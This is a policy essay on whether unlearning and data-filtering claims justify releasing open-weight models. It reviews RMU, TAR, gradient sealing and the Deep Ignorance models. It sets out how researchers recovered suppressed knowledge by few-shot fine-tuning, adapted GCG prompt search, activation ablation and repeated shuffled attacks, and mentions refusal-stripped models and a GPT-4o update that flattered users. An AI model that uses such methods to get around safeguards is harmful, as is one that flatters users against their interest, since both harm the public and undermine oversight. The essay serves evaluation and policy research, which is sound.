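# Should governments treat unlearning claims as grounds for releasing open weights?

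## What it means to claim that a capability has been removed

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify because its developer has published its weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training. Some of these models have skills that worry governments, such as helping to design a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. Developers who want to publish a model sometimes make a removal claim, meaning they say that it lacks a named dangerous capability because they removed it or never trained it in. Suppose a company tells a ministry that its newest model can no longer help anyone hack, and that it will therefore publish the weights next month. The ministry can allow the release, encourage it, try to stop it or ask for proof, but it cannot revisit its decision once the weights are published.

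In October 2026, the Beijing company Moonshot AI said it had removed hacking-related data from the training material for its Kimi K3.1 Pro model while keeping general coding skills, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). On the company's own hacking test, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the measures. Moonshot AI promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November. The lower score shows a reduction in hacking ability but hardly its removal, since the model still beat its predecessor. But regulators will again meet the argument that a model can be released because its developer has taken something dangerous out.

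### What publishing the weights changes

Because a closed model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can see who asks for what, screen requests and answers with separate filters, ban accounts and patch the model quickly. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, points out in CTC Sentinel (2026) that an open-weight model on private hardware has no account to close, no log to read and no provider who could withdraw access. Developers can release filters with the weights, but Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that anyone who has the model can trivially switch them off. Licence terms do not replace these controls either. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) cite the alleged use of Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence explicitly prohibited.

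Nobody can undo an open-weight release, though a developer who keeps a model closed can still release it later. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and returned to the earlier version after outside evaluators found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which has more than three million downloads a month. Even if the company stopped distributing it, every existing copy would keep working.

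That asymmetry is a reason for caution, but withholding open weights also means giving up their benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, sorts these benefits into four groups: outside scrutiny, research, wider adoption, and a broader spread of power over the technology. With open weights, an organisation with sensitive records can run a capable model without sending data to anyone. Researchers can study a model's internals, which a programming interface does not show them, and speakers of a language that big developers neglect can adapt a model to it. AsiaOne reports Moonshot's argument that open models also improve security by helping more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that receive little attention.

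The economic value is harder to estimate. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of open-weight models, so they used an econometric estimate for open-source software instead, which is that it will add about 2.2 percent to national GDPs in the long run. Even Hadley, whose article is mostly a warning, says the article does not argue against publishing weights. A government that blocks a harmless model loses these gains while the block lasts, and it may push users towards a less careful developer's model.

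### Four terms that are easy to confuse

If a user asks a model for a working program to break into a particular make of office router, what happens next depends on what the developer did.

**Refusal training** teaches a model to decline harmful requests but leaves all its knowledge of routers and attacks in the weights. People who have the weights can remove the refusals. Hadley's pilot benchmark put terrorism-related requests to 27 models. Two were publicly available builds that third parties had modified in this way, and they complied with 89 and 100 percent of the requests. Refusal training can be good practice, but it doesn't support a developer's claim that a capability has been removed.

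Under **unlearning**, the developer trains the finished model further to erase what it knows about attacks while keeping the rest of its knowledge. The model then gives a useless or garbled answer to the router request, but the knowledge may still be there and only be harder to reach. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) stresses that nobody can find and delete one item in a model's parameters the way one deletes a row from a database. It says that most methods sold as unlearning for generative models make certain outputs less likely, and have more in common with ordinary safety training than with deletion. Testers have often brought the "forgotten" knowledge back with a little further training.

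With data filtering, the developer deletes descriptions of attacks from the training data before training starts. The resulting model has not been trained on accounts of router break-ins, so its answer to a question about one has to come from general knowledge of programming and networks. Bogen and colleagues report that researchers treat retraining without the offending data as the "gold standard" of unlearning. But removing particular documents does not guarantee that their content can't be inferred from the documents that remain.

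**Tamper resistance** is a property of the resulting model, and a developer may seek it by either unlearning or filtering. If the user who got a poor answer about the router downloads the weights, trains the model on a collection of attack programs and asks again, tamper resistance is the effort this takes before the answer becomes useful. It is always a matter of degree because, according to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. A claim that a model "resists tampering" therefore means little without the attack budget, which is the data, training steps, computing power and skill that the testers allowed the attacker.

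### From removal to release: five conditions

For a removal claim to justify a release, five conditions have to hold.

1. **Absence.** The model lacks the capability however a user asks for it.
2. **Durability.** It still lacks the capability after any tampering that a plausible attacker could afford.
3. **No outside supply.** Documents, tools or other models cannot put the capability back at the time of use.
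4. **Coverage.** The tests behind the claim measure the harm that matters.
5. **Independent checking.** Someone other than the developer has confirmed all this.

It is hard to establish that a model lacks a capability, because a capability is more than a set of facts. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) describe knowledge as fairly localised, whereas a capability arises from many pieces of knowledge working together, often pieces that are harmless individually. A model that no longer knows particular attacks might reconstruct some of them from basic programming concepts. Bogen and colleagues make the same point about school chemistry. The curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, but a model that knew none of it would be of little use. If the capability is still present, a user can recover it without modifying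 the published model, by rewording the question or asking for the parts separately.

If the removal isn't durable, people may end up using an unsafe version of a model that was safe when published. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and actors with resources comparable to a developer's own, and they argue that the interaction between these groups matters most. One professional team can restore the capability and post the result for ordinary users to download, so tests should assume the resources of the most capable party willing to share its work, which may far exceed a typical user's. Even so, an attack may not require much money. Casper and colleagues observe that a model that resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning may still be broken in minutes for tens of dollars, but they leave open whether finding suitable training data is a real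 obstacle. Developers such as OpenAI therefore run worst-case fine-tuning tests, in which they train their own model to be as dangerous as possible before deciding whether to release it.

The condition about outside supply would matter even if removal were perfect. *UnUnlearning* (Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues, 2024) shows why with a toy example. A model has learned that a thing with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, that a big striped cat is a tiger, and that a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. The developer deletes "tiger" completely but leaves "big", "striped" and "cat", because the model needs them for other purposes. A user can then define a tiger in the prompt, and the model will reason about tigers as before. In the paper's notation, M(x) ≈ M̂(prompt + x), meaning that with the right prompt, the unlearned model M̂ answers a forbidden question x much as the original model M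 did. The argument also applies to filtering the training data, since the best result any unlearning method could achieve is a model that was never trained on the material.

*UnUnlearning* argues from examples and reports no measurements, but Casper and colleagues point to an experiment in which a model without knowledge of biological threats could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or paper containing the answer. One objection is that a person who already has the right paper has most of what the removal was meant to deny. That is partly true, and it is why removal may still be worth something. But Bogen and colleagues argue that someone may have a recipe without understanding it, and that a model helps a good deal by explaining the difficult steps. Models with search tools can also find some of this material themselves. Casper and colleagues say nobody had directly tested,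 in large models, how much worse a model that lacks the knowledge but has a search tool performs on a long, realistic task than one that has the knowledge.

Coverage fails when a test does not measure the abilities that make a model dangerous. Much unlearning research relies on WMDP, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A model can do badly on such a test and still help with a project lasting weeks, and Bogen and colleagues note that the format cannot test the open-ended reasoning that a user might draw on. A claim can also omit whole categories of risk, as a true claim about hacking would omit biology. In Hadley's pilot, models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those about operational security, planning by AI agents and autonomous operations. The pilot measured refusals,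 not removal, but a developer who tests only for the questions it expects will miss other categories whichever it measures.

Unlike the other four conditions, independent checking concerns what a government has grounds to believe, and a model could meet the other four without it. It matters because the developer wants to publish and also chooses the test, the attack budget and when to stop looking. Moonshot's two percentages came from an internal benchmark, and no outsider had repeated the comparison when the company announced them. An auditor would need more than a chat window to repeat it. Tse and colleagues call for access to the weights and internal states, because tampering acts on those.

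An official who is 90 percent confident in each of the four conditions (absence, durability, no outside supply and coverage), and who treats them as independent, should be only about 66 percent confident that all four hold. The conditions are probably somewhat correlated, so the true figure could be higher. Still, four fairly reassuring test reports can together make a rather weak case for releasing weights, which is irreversible.

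### Low marginal risk, the other ground for release

A developer can argue for release without having removed any capability, on the grounds that the marginal risk is low. Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond that from existing models and tools. If a free model already gives the same help, another one changes little. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, names closed models and older technologies as two possible baselines for this comparison. It also summarises a six-step method from *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), in which the analyst specifies the threat, describes the risk that exists without open models, describes the defences already in place, gives evidence of the risk the release would add, assesses how hard that added risk is to defend against, and states the remaining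 uncertainty. Analysis of two kinds of misuse with this method found a low marginal risk for one and a considerable risk for the other, so the method does not give a general verdict on open weights.

How much risk a release appears to add depends on which models it is compared with. NIST, the US standards institute, tested Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, and found it better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model in that field. A joint British and American evaluation, which CTC Sentinel cites, put K3 well behind the best closed American systems: it completed an average of 17 steps of a 32-step attack, compared with 28.5 for the closed systems. K3 therefore added capability relative to open models but seems to have added none relative to closed ones, except that the operator of a closed model can cut off an abuser and nobody can do that with K3. The baseline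 also shifts with every release, because the next developer can argue that their model adds little to what already exists. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases, each acceptable alone, can compound into a large one. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) adds that the gap between open-weight and leading closed models has narrowed considerably, which makes it harder to argue that a new release is harmless because it trails the frontier.

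Moonshot used both grounds. It described the data it had removed and said it did not want to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A model could meet that second standard and still be very good at hacking. Testing the first claim requires a search for the missing skill, while testing the second requires a comparison with rival models and tools. A ministry that receives a letter mixing the two should ask which one the developer is prepared to defend.

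### What a government can do with the claim

At a minimum, a government can file the claim, and perhaps publish it, without attaching any legal consequence. This does little harm if the claim is false, provided that nobody mistakes the filing for approval. It may even be useful, because a dated and specific statement gives outside testers something to check.

A government can grant permission to release weights only if it has the legal power to forbid their release. Without that power, a developer can publish regardless of what officials think of its evidence. Where the power exists, a mistake in granting permission lasts longer than a mistake in any other response, because the weights stay in circulation even if the government withdraws the permit.

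An exemption releases the developer from duties such as testing or reporting incidents. If a removal claim exempts the developer from testing for the dangerous capability, the reasoning is circular, because the government has accepted the claim as a reason not to check whether it is true.

Bogen and colleagues suggest that judges and regulators will have to accept reasonable best efforts from developers who use unlearning, and ask whether a company took sensible steps instead of demanding a perfect result. That standard is workable for deciding fines after the event but poor for deciding release, since a developer can make every reasonable effort and still publish a model whose removed capability a competent team can restore in an afternoon. If the developer also had a liability shield, which protects it from paying when somebody misuses the model, the victims would bear the loss. A developer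 that obtained a shield in advance would also have less reason to keep looking for the flaw that makes the capability recoverable.

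## Two methods for removing dangerous knowledge, and the tests that undid them

Anyone who has a model's weights can test whether its developer really removed something, by trying to recover it. Since 2024, researchers have tested two well-known methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a finished model this way. RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning) scrambles what the model computes when it reads dangerous text. TAR (Tamper Attack Resistance) adds repeated attacks on the model during training so that later attacks will fail. Both did well in their inventors' tests. Other researchers then recovered nearly all the knowledge RMU had suppressed, using a handful of texts, and found that TAR's protection could fail when they changed small details of the test.

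### A public test of dangerous knowledge

RMU appeared in March 2024 together with WMDP, the test that many later studies use to grade unlearning. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, complained that governments and the large AI companies kept their tests of dangerous capabilities private, which left everyone else without a test to use. They had academics and consultants write multiple-choice questions, at a cost of more than $200,000. The published version has 3,668 questions: 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses will score about 25 percent.

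Publishing an exam on how to build weapons would be dangerous, so Li and colleagues collected questions about knowledge close to the dangerous kind. A cyberweapon, for example, needs a payload, a trigger and a way to spread, and a question can cover one of these without describing a weapon. They also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive and used them as a private check. A small open model, Zephyr-7B, scored about the same on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence, though from a single model, that the public biology questions track the more dangerous knowledge.

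Li and colleagues think a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, while a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. The inference from a low score is sensible for a model that nobody has trained with the test in mind. But unlearning claims are only made about models whose developers have just trained them to do badly on this subject, and for those models the inference is much weaker.

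### How RMU works

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each layer of the model turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes them to the next layer. RMU trains the model to produce junk activations at one chosen layer whenever the text is dangerous, and it goes like this:

1. The developer keeps a frozen copy of the original model and gathers two piles of text. Li and colleagues used biology papers and hacking-related passages from GitHub, a site for sharing code, as the dangerous pile, and Wikipedia text as the ordinary pile.
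2. The developer draws a random direction u, a list of random numbers scaled to length one, and keeps it for the whole of training.
3. On dangerous text, training pushes the activations h(t) of each token t towards c·u, where the number c sets how large they should become. The forget loss is F = average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖².
4. On ordinary text, training holds the activations close to those of the frozen copy, h₀(t). The retain loss is R = average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖².

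Training then minimises the sum L = F + αR, where α sets the weight given to preserving ordinary knowledge. The model forgets too much if α is too small and keeps the dangerous knowledge if α is too large. Li and colleagues changed the weights of only three layers. On dangerous text, the unchanged later layers receive an oversized signal in an arbitrary direction and can do little with it.

Li and colleagues reported these scores, in percent, before and after RMU. MMLU is a standard multiple-choice test of general knowledge covering 57 subjects.

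| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP computer security | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

RMU lowered scores on dangerous knowledge most of the way to the guessing level, while scores on general knowledge fell by one or two points. SCRUB, the best rival method on biology, only got Zephyr-7B's biology score down to 43.8 and lowered its MMLU score by about seven points. RMU's small average loss hides sharp drops on the MMLU sections for virology and computer security, which test introductory material. Li and colleagues did not use RMU to remove chemistry knowledge because they were unsure whether the benefit would justify the damage to the model.

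The researchers also tried to break their own method. They trained simple classifiers to predict the right answers from the unlearned model's activations, and these did barely better than chance. Then they ran GCG, an automated search for a string of text that makes a model comply. Against the original Yi-34B it succeeded within 50 search steps, but against the unlearned version it produced only gibberish after 2,500 steps and more than seven hours on a high-end chip. They ran GCG on only two questions, one from biology and one from computer security, which is too few to show how reliably the method resists the attack.

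Li and colleagues designed RMU for companies that serve a closed model and can apply unlearning just before users get access. They suspected that RMU, which changes three layers, might hide knowledge more than remove it. They thought unlearning could still make an open model less useful to attackers "out of the box", but wrote that it did not address relearning in open models. So a developer who cites these scores as grounds for publishing weights is using them for a purpose that Li and colleagues had ruled out.

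### How the knowledge came back

To compare attacks, it helps to ask what part of the lost score an attacker regains:

recovered share = (score after attack − score after unlearning) ÷ (original score − score after unlearning)

In a made-up example, a model scores 64 before unlearning, 31 after it and 60 after an attack. The attacker has regained 29 of the 33 lost points, so the recovered share is 88 percent. The share is zero if the attack regains no points and 100 percent if it restores the original score.

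Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, attacked the unlearned version of Zephyr-7B that RMU's inventors had published. They measured its WMDP biology score at 64.4 before unlearning and 29.9 after. The table gives the score after each attack and the recovered share, calculated with the formula above.

| Attack | What the attacker drew on | Score | Recovered share |
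|---|---|---|---|
| Reading answers off the middle layers | nothing extra | 31.8 | 6% |
| A search for text to put before the question | six WMDP questions | 53.9 | 70% |
| Deleting the weights that do the suppressing | dangerous texts and general questions | 54.0 | 70% |
| Fine-tuning on harmless text | ten texts | 61.6 | 92% |
| Fine-tuning on dangerous text | five texts | 62.4 | 94% |
| Cancelling a direction in the activations | the original model, for comparison | 64.7 | 101% |

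Five texts are too few to teach a model a field of biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The recovery from harmless texts is stronger evidence, because those texts came from material designed not to overlap with the dangerous material, yet fine-tuning on 1,000 of them restored the model completely. The attacks also did little harm to the model's general performance. After fine-tuning on five texts, it scored 58.0 on MMLU, almost exactly the original's score.

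The text search in the second row is an adapted form of GCG, the attack that had failed for seven hours in the inventors' demonstration. RMU adds its noise once the model recognises a dangerous topic, so Łucki and colleagues changed GCG's objective to find an opening that would stop the model from recognising the topic. The attack worked once it was adapted to how RMU operates.

The tests also included a model with ordinary refusal training on the same subjects. After fine-tuning on five dangerous texts, that model regained about 81 percent of its lost score, while the RMU model regained about 94 percent. A model treated with NPO, another unlearning method, regained only about 51 percent. On this evidence, RMU was if anything easier to undo than the refusal training it was supposed to improve on, although it hid the knowledge better from anyone reading the model's middle layers.

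A post on the forum LessWrong, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, offers an explanation. RMU seems to work mostly by adding junk to the model's internal signal, and cancelling that junk brought back a large proportion of the knowledge. Some knowledge stayed out of reach even then, which points to RMU also having a deeper effect. The fine-tuning results suggest that this remaining knowledge wasn't permanently removed either.

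One could object that an attacker who trains on dangerous texts is simply teaching the model again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed an experiment to address that objection. They define removal strictly, for facts that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning method, then U has removed the fact only if the mutual information I(U(θ); Y) is 0. In that case the weights after unlearning carry no information about which answer is true, and would have looked the same if the other answer had been true.

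Nobody can compute that quantity for a real model, so Deeb and Roger estimated it. They took sets of facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events, and had the model unlearn all of them. Then they retrained it on 628 of the facts, four fifths of the total, and tested it on the other 157. If unlearning had removed the facts, retraining on some should not bring back the others. They mainly used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and tried three unlearning methods: one that reverses ordinary training on the unwanted facts, one that trains the model on wrong answers, and RMU.

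For knowledge the model had picked up in its original training, accuracy on the unseen facts returned to at least 88 percent of what the original model reached after the same retraining. This ratio runs higher than the recovered share. In the invented example, where the scores were 64 and 31, a ratio of 88 percent would correspond to a score of about 56 and a recovered share of about 77 percent. Even a model that had regained nothing would show a ratio of 48 percent. The finding is still bad for the methods, but comparing the 88 percent directly with other studies' figures somewhat overstates the attack's success.

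Stronger unlearning did not help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to ruin the model's ordinary knowledge, retraining still brought the forgotten facts back. Deeb and Roger found one exception. When they taught the model invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, two of the three methods held up well, with ratios below 35 percent. Facts that a model learned late and superficially seem easier to erase. A developer could therefore run an honest test on invented facts, get a good result and still learn little about whether unlearning would remove the biology that the model absorbed over months of training.

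Łucki and colleagues report that Che and colleagues ran a series of off-the-shelf tampering attacks against eight removal techniques, including RMU, and that all eight were susceptible to some extent. Governments therefore have reason not to dismiss the RMU results as the failure of one unusually weak early method.

These recoveries have limits as evidence. The models were small, and WMDP scores measure answers to exam questions, so a recovered share of 94 percent does not mean that 94 percent of the ability to help with a weapon returned. Deeb and Roger note that their design can't test the removal of a skill like coding, since no one can split a skill into unrelated facts. But the developer relied on a drop in the same exam scores to claim that the knowledge was gone, so by that standard the recovered scores are evidence that it came back.

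### TAR: attacking the model during training

If fine-tuning undoes unlearning, an obvious remedy is to train the model to withstand it. Tamirisa and colleagues tried this in 2024 with TAR. They first applied an unlearning step similar to RMU, which pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards random directions. Then they trained the model so that this protection would survive fine-tuning attacks.

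This second stage works on two levels. On the inner level, a simulated attacker takes the current weights θ and fine-tunes them for several steps on harmful data, which produces attacked weights a(θ). On the outer level, the developer adjusts the original θ so that the model is still safe after the attack:

choose θ to minimise: average over simulated attacks a of D(a(θ)) + λ·R(θ)

Here D measures how dangerous the attacked model is, R measures the damage to ordinary abilities, and λ balances the two. Because D is computed on a(θ) rather than θ, TAR trains the model to be harmless after somebody has tried to make it dangerous, while RMU trains it only to be harmless as it stands. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) gives this objective for a version of TAR that protects refusals, where D is high when the attacked model prefers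 a harmful answer to a refusal.

The method takes a lot of compute because every adjustment on the outer level requires running an attack first. When Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions, they simulated attacks of four to sixteen steps, or weight updates. A real attacker can run thousands of steps. TAR therefore depends on protection against short simulated attacks carrying over to longer and different ones.

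TAR's inventors claimed that it withstood fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps, and they reported testing it against 28 adversaries. However, most of those adversaries used the same kind of attack with different settings.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024, later published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025), Qi, Wei and colleagues retested TAR on a model its inventors had published, a version of Llama 3 8B with restricted biology knowledge. They also tested RepNoise, a related defence. They deliberately used only the kinds of attack that the inventors had said their defences would resist. For TAR, they took four attack set-ups from the original work and added two. All six ran for 1,000 steps, well within the 5,000 that TAR was claimed to withstand. Both additions changed how the size of the updates varied over time, and one used harmless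 biology text instead of dangerous text.

The results shifted a good deal when Qi and colleagues made modest changes to the tests: shuffling the order of the training examples, running the same attack with a different program, slightly adjusting the attack's settings, or changing the wording around the test questions. Shuffling was the most revealing change. The original code for RepNoise kept the examples in a fixed order, so every run of the attack gave the same result. Qi and colleagues turned shuffling on, kept the model, data, code and settings the same, and ran the attack five times. For both RepNoise and TAR, trying different random orders could be enough to make the defence fail.

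An attacker can repeat the attack as often as they like. If each run has a one in ten chance of breaking a defence, and the runs are independent, thirty runs have about a 96 percent chance of breaking it at least once. A developer who runs the attack once will most likely see it fail and honestly report that the defence held. But for a release that nobody can reverse, the relevant question is whether the defence would survive repeated attempts.

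Qi and colleagues also found that WMDP scores were sometimes unrelated to whether a model had unlearned particular kinds of weapons knowledge. This makes the private biology check described above, which used one model and one method, less reassuring. They still credited the teams behind both defences with stating their assumptions clearly, which made the re-tests possible, and thought later versions might do better.

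In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues reported that safeguards can also be defeated without fine-tuning. In their tests, two simple attacks raised the share of harmful requests that protected models answered from mostly below 10 percent to between 16 and 96 percent. However, the study tested refusals, not the removal of knowledge.

### Where unlearning stands in 2026

Unlearning methods have changed since the 2024 re-tests, but their inventors still report better results than outsiders find. In their survey of open problems, Casper and colleagues write that defenders often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of adversarial examples. When other teams attack, the best methods withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps, and standard unlearning often fails within dozens. Methods that do survive repeated fine-tuning tend to considerably reduce the model's general knowledge and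 fluency.

Casper and colleagues suggest that unlearning algorithms might work better if developers ran them for much longer, during the original training, or against a wider range of simulated attacks. They also allow that training a finished model may never deeply remove some kinds of knowledge. They see more promise in leaving the data out of training from the start, which the next section covers.

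A newer line of work tries to stop a model from acquiring a capability, whether or not the model had it before. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) starts from the observation that most unlearning controls what a model outputs now but not how fast it can learn later. Fine-tuning changes a model by following gradients, which determine how to adjust each weight. Two models can give identical answers at release but have very different gradients when somebody trains them on dangerous text, so one will learn it quickly and the other slowly.

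Gradient sealing has three stages. The developer first trains a throwaway copy of the model briefly on forbidden material and records which internal switches open as it learns. The developer then discards the copy, returns to the original weights and trains those switches towards a strongly negative setting, where the gradient passing through them is close to zero and an attacker's training signal has little effect. Finally, the developer applies ordinary unlearning, along with the usual training to preserve the model's other abilities.

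On WMDP, the gains over other defences were small. Li, Wang and colleagues used Zephyr-7B and gave the attacker different documents from the defender's. After 125 attack updates, the sealed model scored 34.1 on biology, against 34.8 for RMU and 65.4 for a model with no defence. On computer security it scored 30.2, against 31.1 for the best rival. Differences of under one point are weak grounds for changing a decision about release.

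RMU's score after the attack was 34.8. Even if that model had started at the guessing level of 25, the attacker would have regained only about a quarter of the lost score. In 2024, Łucki and colleagues regained 94 percent with five texts, on the same base model and the same questions. A shortage of data can't explain the weaker 2026 result, since Li, Wang and colleagues used 2,000 examples (125 updates of 16 each). The cause is probably some mixture of other differences. The two teams used different copies of RMU, training techniques and settings, and Li, Wang and colleagues trained with very small updates. A ministry would think RMU fairly robust if it saw only the 2026 figure, but worthless if it saw only the 2024 one.

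A recovered share therefore can't be interpreted without the attack budget, which should also count persistence. Casper and colleagues point out that researchers measure budgets in different units, including tokens, steps, computing power and effort, which makes studies hard to compare. For a release decision, the sensible figure is the highest share that any competent team has recovered on a plausible budget. An average across attacks would be misleading, because weak attacks would lower it without making the strongest attack any less effective.

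Gradient sealing did worse when Li, Wang and colleagues tried it on larger models, using a separate test in which the model must not learn facts about invented authors. They counted only attacks that left the model at least 90 percent as useful as before. On Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, sealing cut the attacker's best result from 50.1 to 27.9 percent when attacker and defender had different data. On Qwen3.5-9B, the largest model they tried, the attacker reached 98.4 percent with sealing and 98.5 percent without. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attacker did better against the sealed model than the unprotected one, scoring 86.2 percent against 53.7. Giving the defender the attacker's exact data on Qwen3.5-9B only delayed the attack. The score halfway through fell from 90.9 to 45.1 percent, but the attacker's best result was still 96.1 percent.

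A government deciding about a leading open-weight model in late 2026 has little directly relevant evidence. The recovery studies above used models of seven or eight billion parameters, and *Distinguishable Deletion* (May 2026), which proposes another unlearning method, still describes Zephyr-7B, a model from 2023, as the standard one for WMDP. Large models may hold knowledge in more places, which would make it harder to remove, or they may relearn it faster from less data. Some method may work better at scale than in these tests, but a developer who wants to rely on that possibility should have to demonstrate it.

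### When raising the attacker's cost is enough

Defenders of unlearning can reasonably argue that these tests are too strict. Deeb and Roger concede that complete removal is more than safety strictly requires, since making information sufficiently hard to reach may be enough. Qi and colleagues likewise accept that the defences they broke may still make misuse harder for some adversaries.

Qi and colleagues offer a good template for such a claim in the rating of household safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating covers only that attacker, those tools and that time, so a buyer can decide whether the protection is enough. A developer could likewise describe a model as resisting, for instance, a skilled engineer with 1,000 relevant documents and $5,000 of computing time.

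But model weights differ from safes in two ways. A safe that resists a burglar for fifteen minutes is worth paying for because an alarm may bring someone in that time, whereas nobody interrupts an attacker who works on a downloaded model at home. Opening one safe also doesn't open others of the same make, but anyone can copy a restored model. Suppose restoring a capability takes $50,000 of skilled work and 1,000 people want to misuse it. Having to pay separately would deter nearly all of them, but if one group pays and shares the model, the cost averages $50 per person.

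Making removed knowledge harder to recover does the most good where attackers work alone, have little skill and would cause limited harm. If a model could help with petty online fraud, a removal that stops people who would give up after ten minutes prevents some of that fraud. Delay also helps when the danger fades with time. Knowledge of a software flaw is much less useful after the owners of the affected systems have repaired it, so a removal that holds for two months might cover most of the risk. In cases like these a government could reasonably count the safeguard in favour of release, provided the developer has measured how much effort recovery takes by having someone try hard to do it.

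Another argument for imperfect safeguards is that they protect well-meaning users, such as a hospital or school that adapts a model for its own purposes and doesn't want to restore dangerous knowledge. This protection depends heavily on the removal method, and RMU fails badly, because fine-tuning on ten harmless texts was enough to restore most of what it had suppressed. Such a user could undo the removal without noticing and then offer the model to the public. A developer who makes this argument should show that the removal survives ordinary fine-tuning, which is easier than surviving an attack.

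When a single successful use of a capability could kill many people, modestly raising the cost of an attack does not support a release. The attackers who matter most are determined, and at the tens of dollars per attack that Casper and colleagues mention, they can afford to fail repeatedly. The RMU results suggest that they may also need very little training data.

Anyone with enough data can teach a model something it never knew, so no removal method can make a capability harder to restore than to teach from scratch. If a developer could show that its unlearned model relearned the material as slowly as a comparable model that had never seen it, a government would have good reason to treat the capability as absent from the weights. Neither RMU nor TAR has come near that standard in outside tests. Training on five texts brought back biology that Zephyr-7B had supposedly forgotten, and five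 texts would not have been enough to teach it that biology from scratch.

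## Leaving dangerous data out of training: the Deep Ignorance models

An unlearning method may at best imitate a model that never saw the dangerous material. To test how well such models hold up, researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford built several in August 2025. For *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), they removed text related to biological threats from a training set, trained language models from scratch on what remained, and then tried to teach the missing material back. The filtered models withstood far more retraining than the unlearned models the team also tested. In October 2026, a second team proved that missing information alone can't guarantee slow relearning, and argued that much of the resistance came from the particular way the models' weights were represented.

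### How the filter chose what to remove

Nobody can read the hundreds of millions of documents in a modern training set, so O'Brien and colleagues filtered theirs automatically in two stages. They first used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms that rarely occur in ordinary text from 15,231 scientific papers that experts had labelled as closely related to biothreats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 91 percent of the total, went straight into the training set. In the second stage, a small classifier (a model that sorts documents into two groups) could check the remaining documents and return the harmless ones to the training set. Even with both stages running throughout, filtering added less than 1 percent to the computation used for training.

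In a test on labelled documents, the term list caught 98 percent of the dangerous ones, but 56 percent of what it flagged was harmless. Nearly all the documents the experts had labelled were scientific papers, so the 98 percent figure needs some caution. The team added versions rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, but the list may still miss dangerous material in other forms.

The team then trained three models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens of general web text followed by 50 billion tokens with a larger share of scientific and instructional material. One model was trained on unfiltered data. For the "strong filter" model, the team removed every flagged document, which was 8.4 percent of the first phase and 9.4 percent of the second. The "weak filter" model had the same first phase as the strong filter model, but in the second phase the team kept flagged documents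 that the classifier cleared, so only 5 percent was removed. All three models had the same design and amount of training, so the differences in their scores should come from the filtering.

### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on WMDP's biology questions, so they used two harder versions of the test. One drops every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which leaves 868. The other has 1,076 questions and makes the model rate each possible answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25 percent on either version. The table gives the results in percent, and its last column averages MMLU with three tests of common sense and reading.

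| Model | Biothreat test, options shown | Biothreat test, options hidden | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Strong filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Weak filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |

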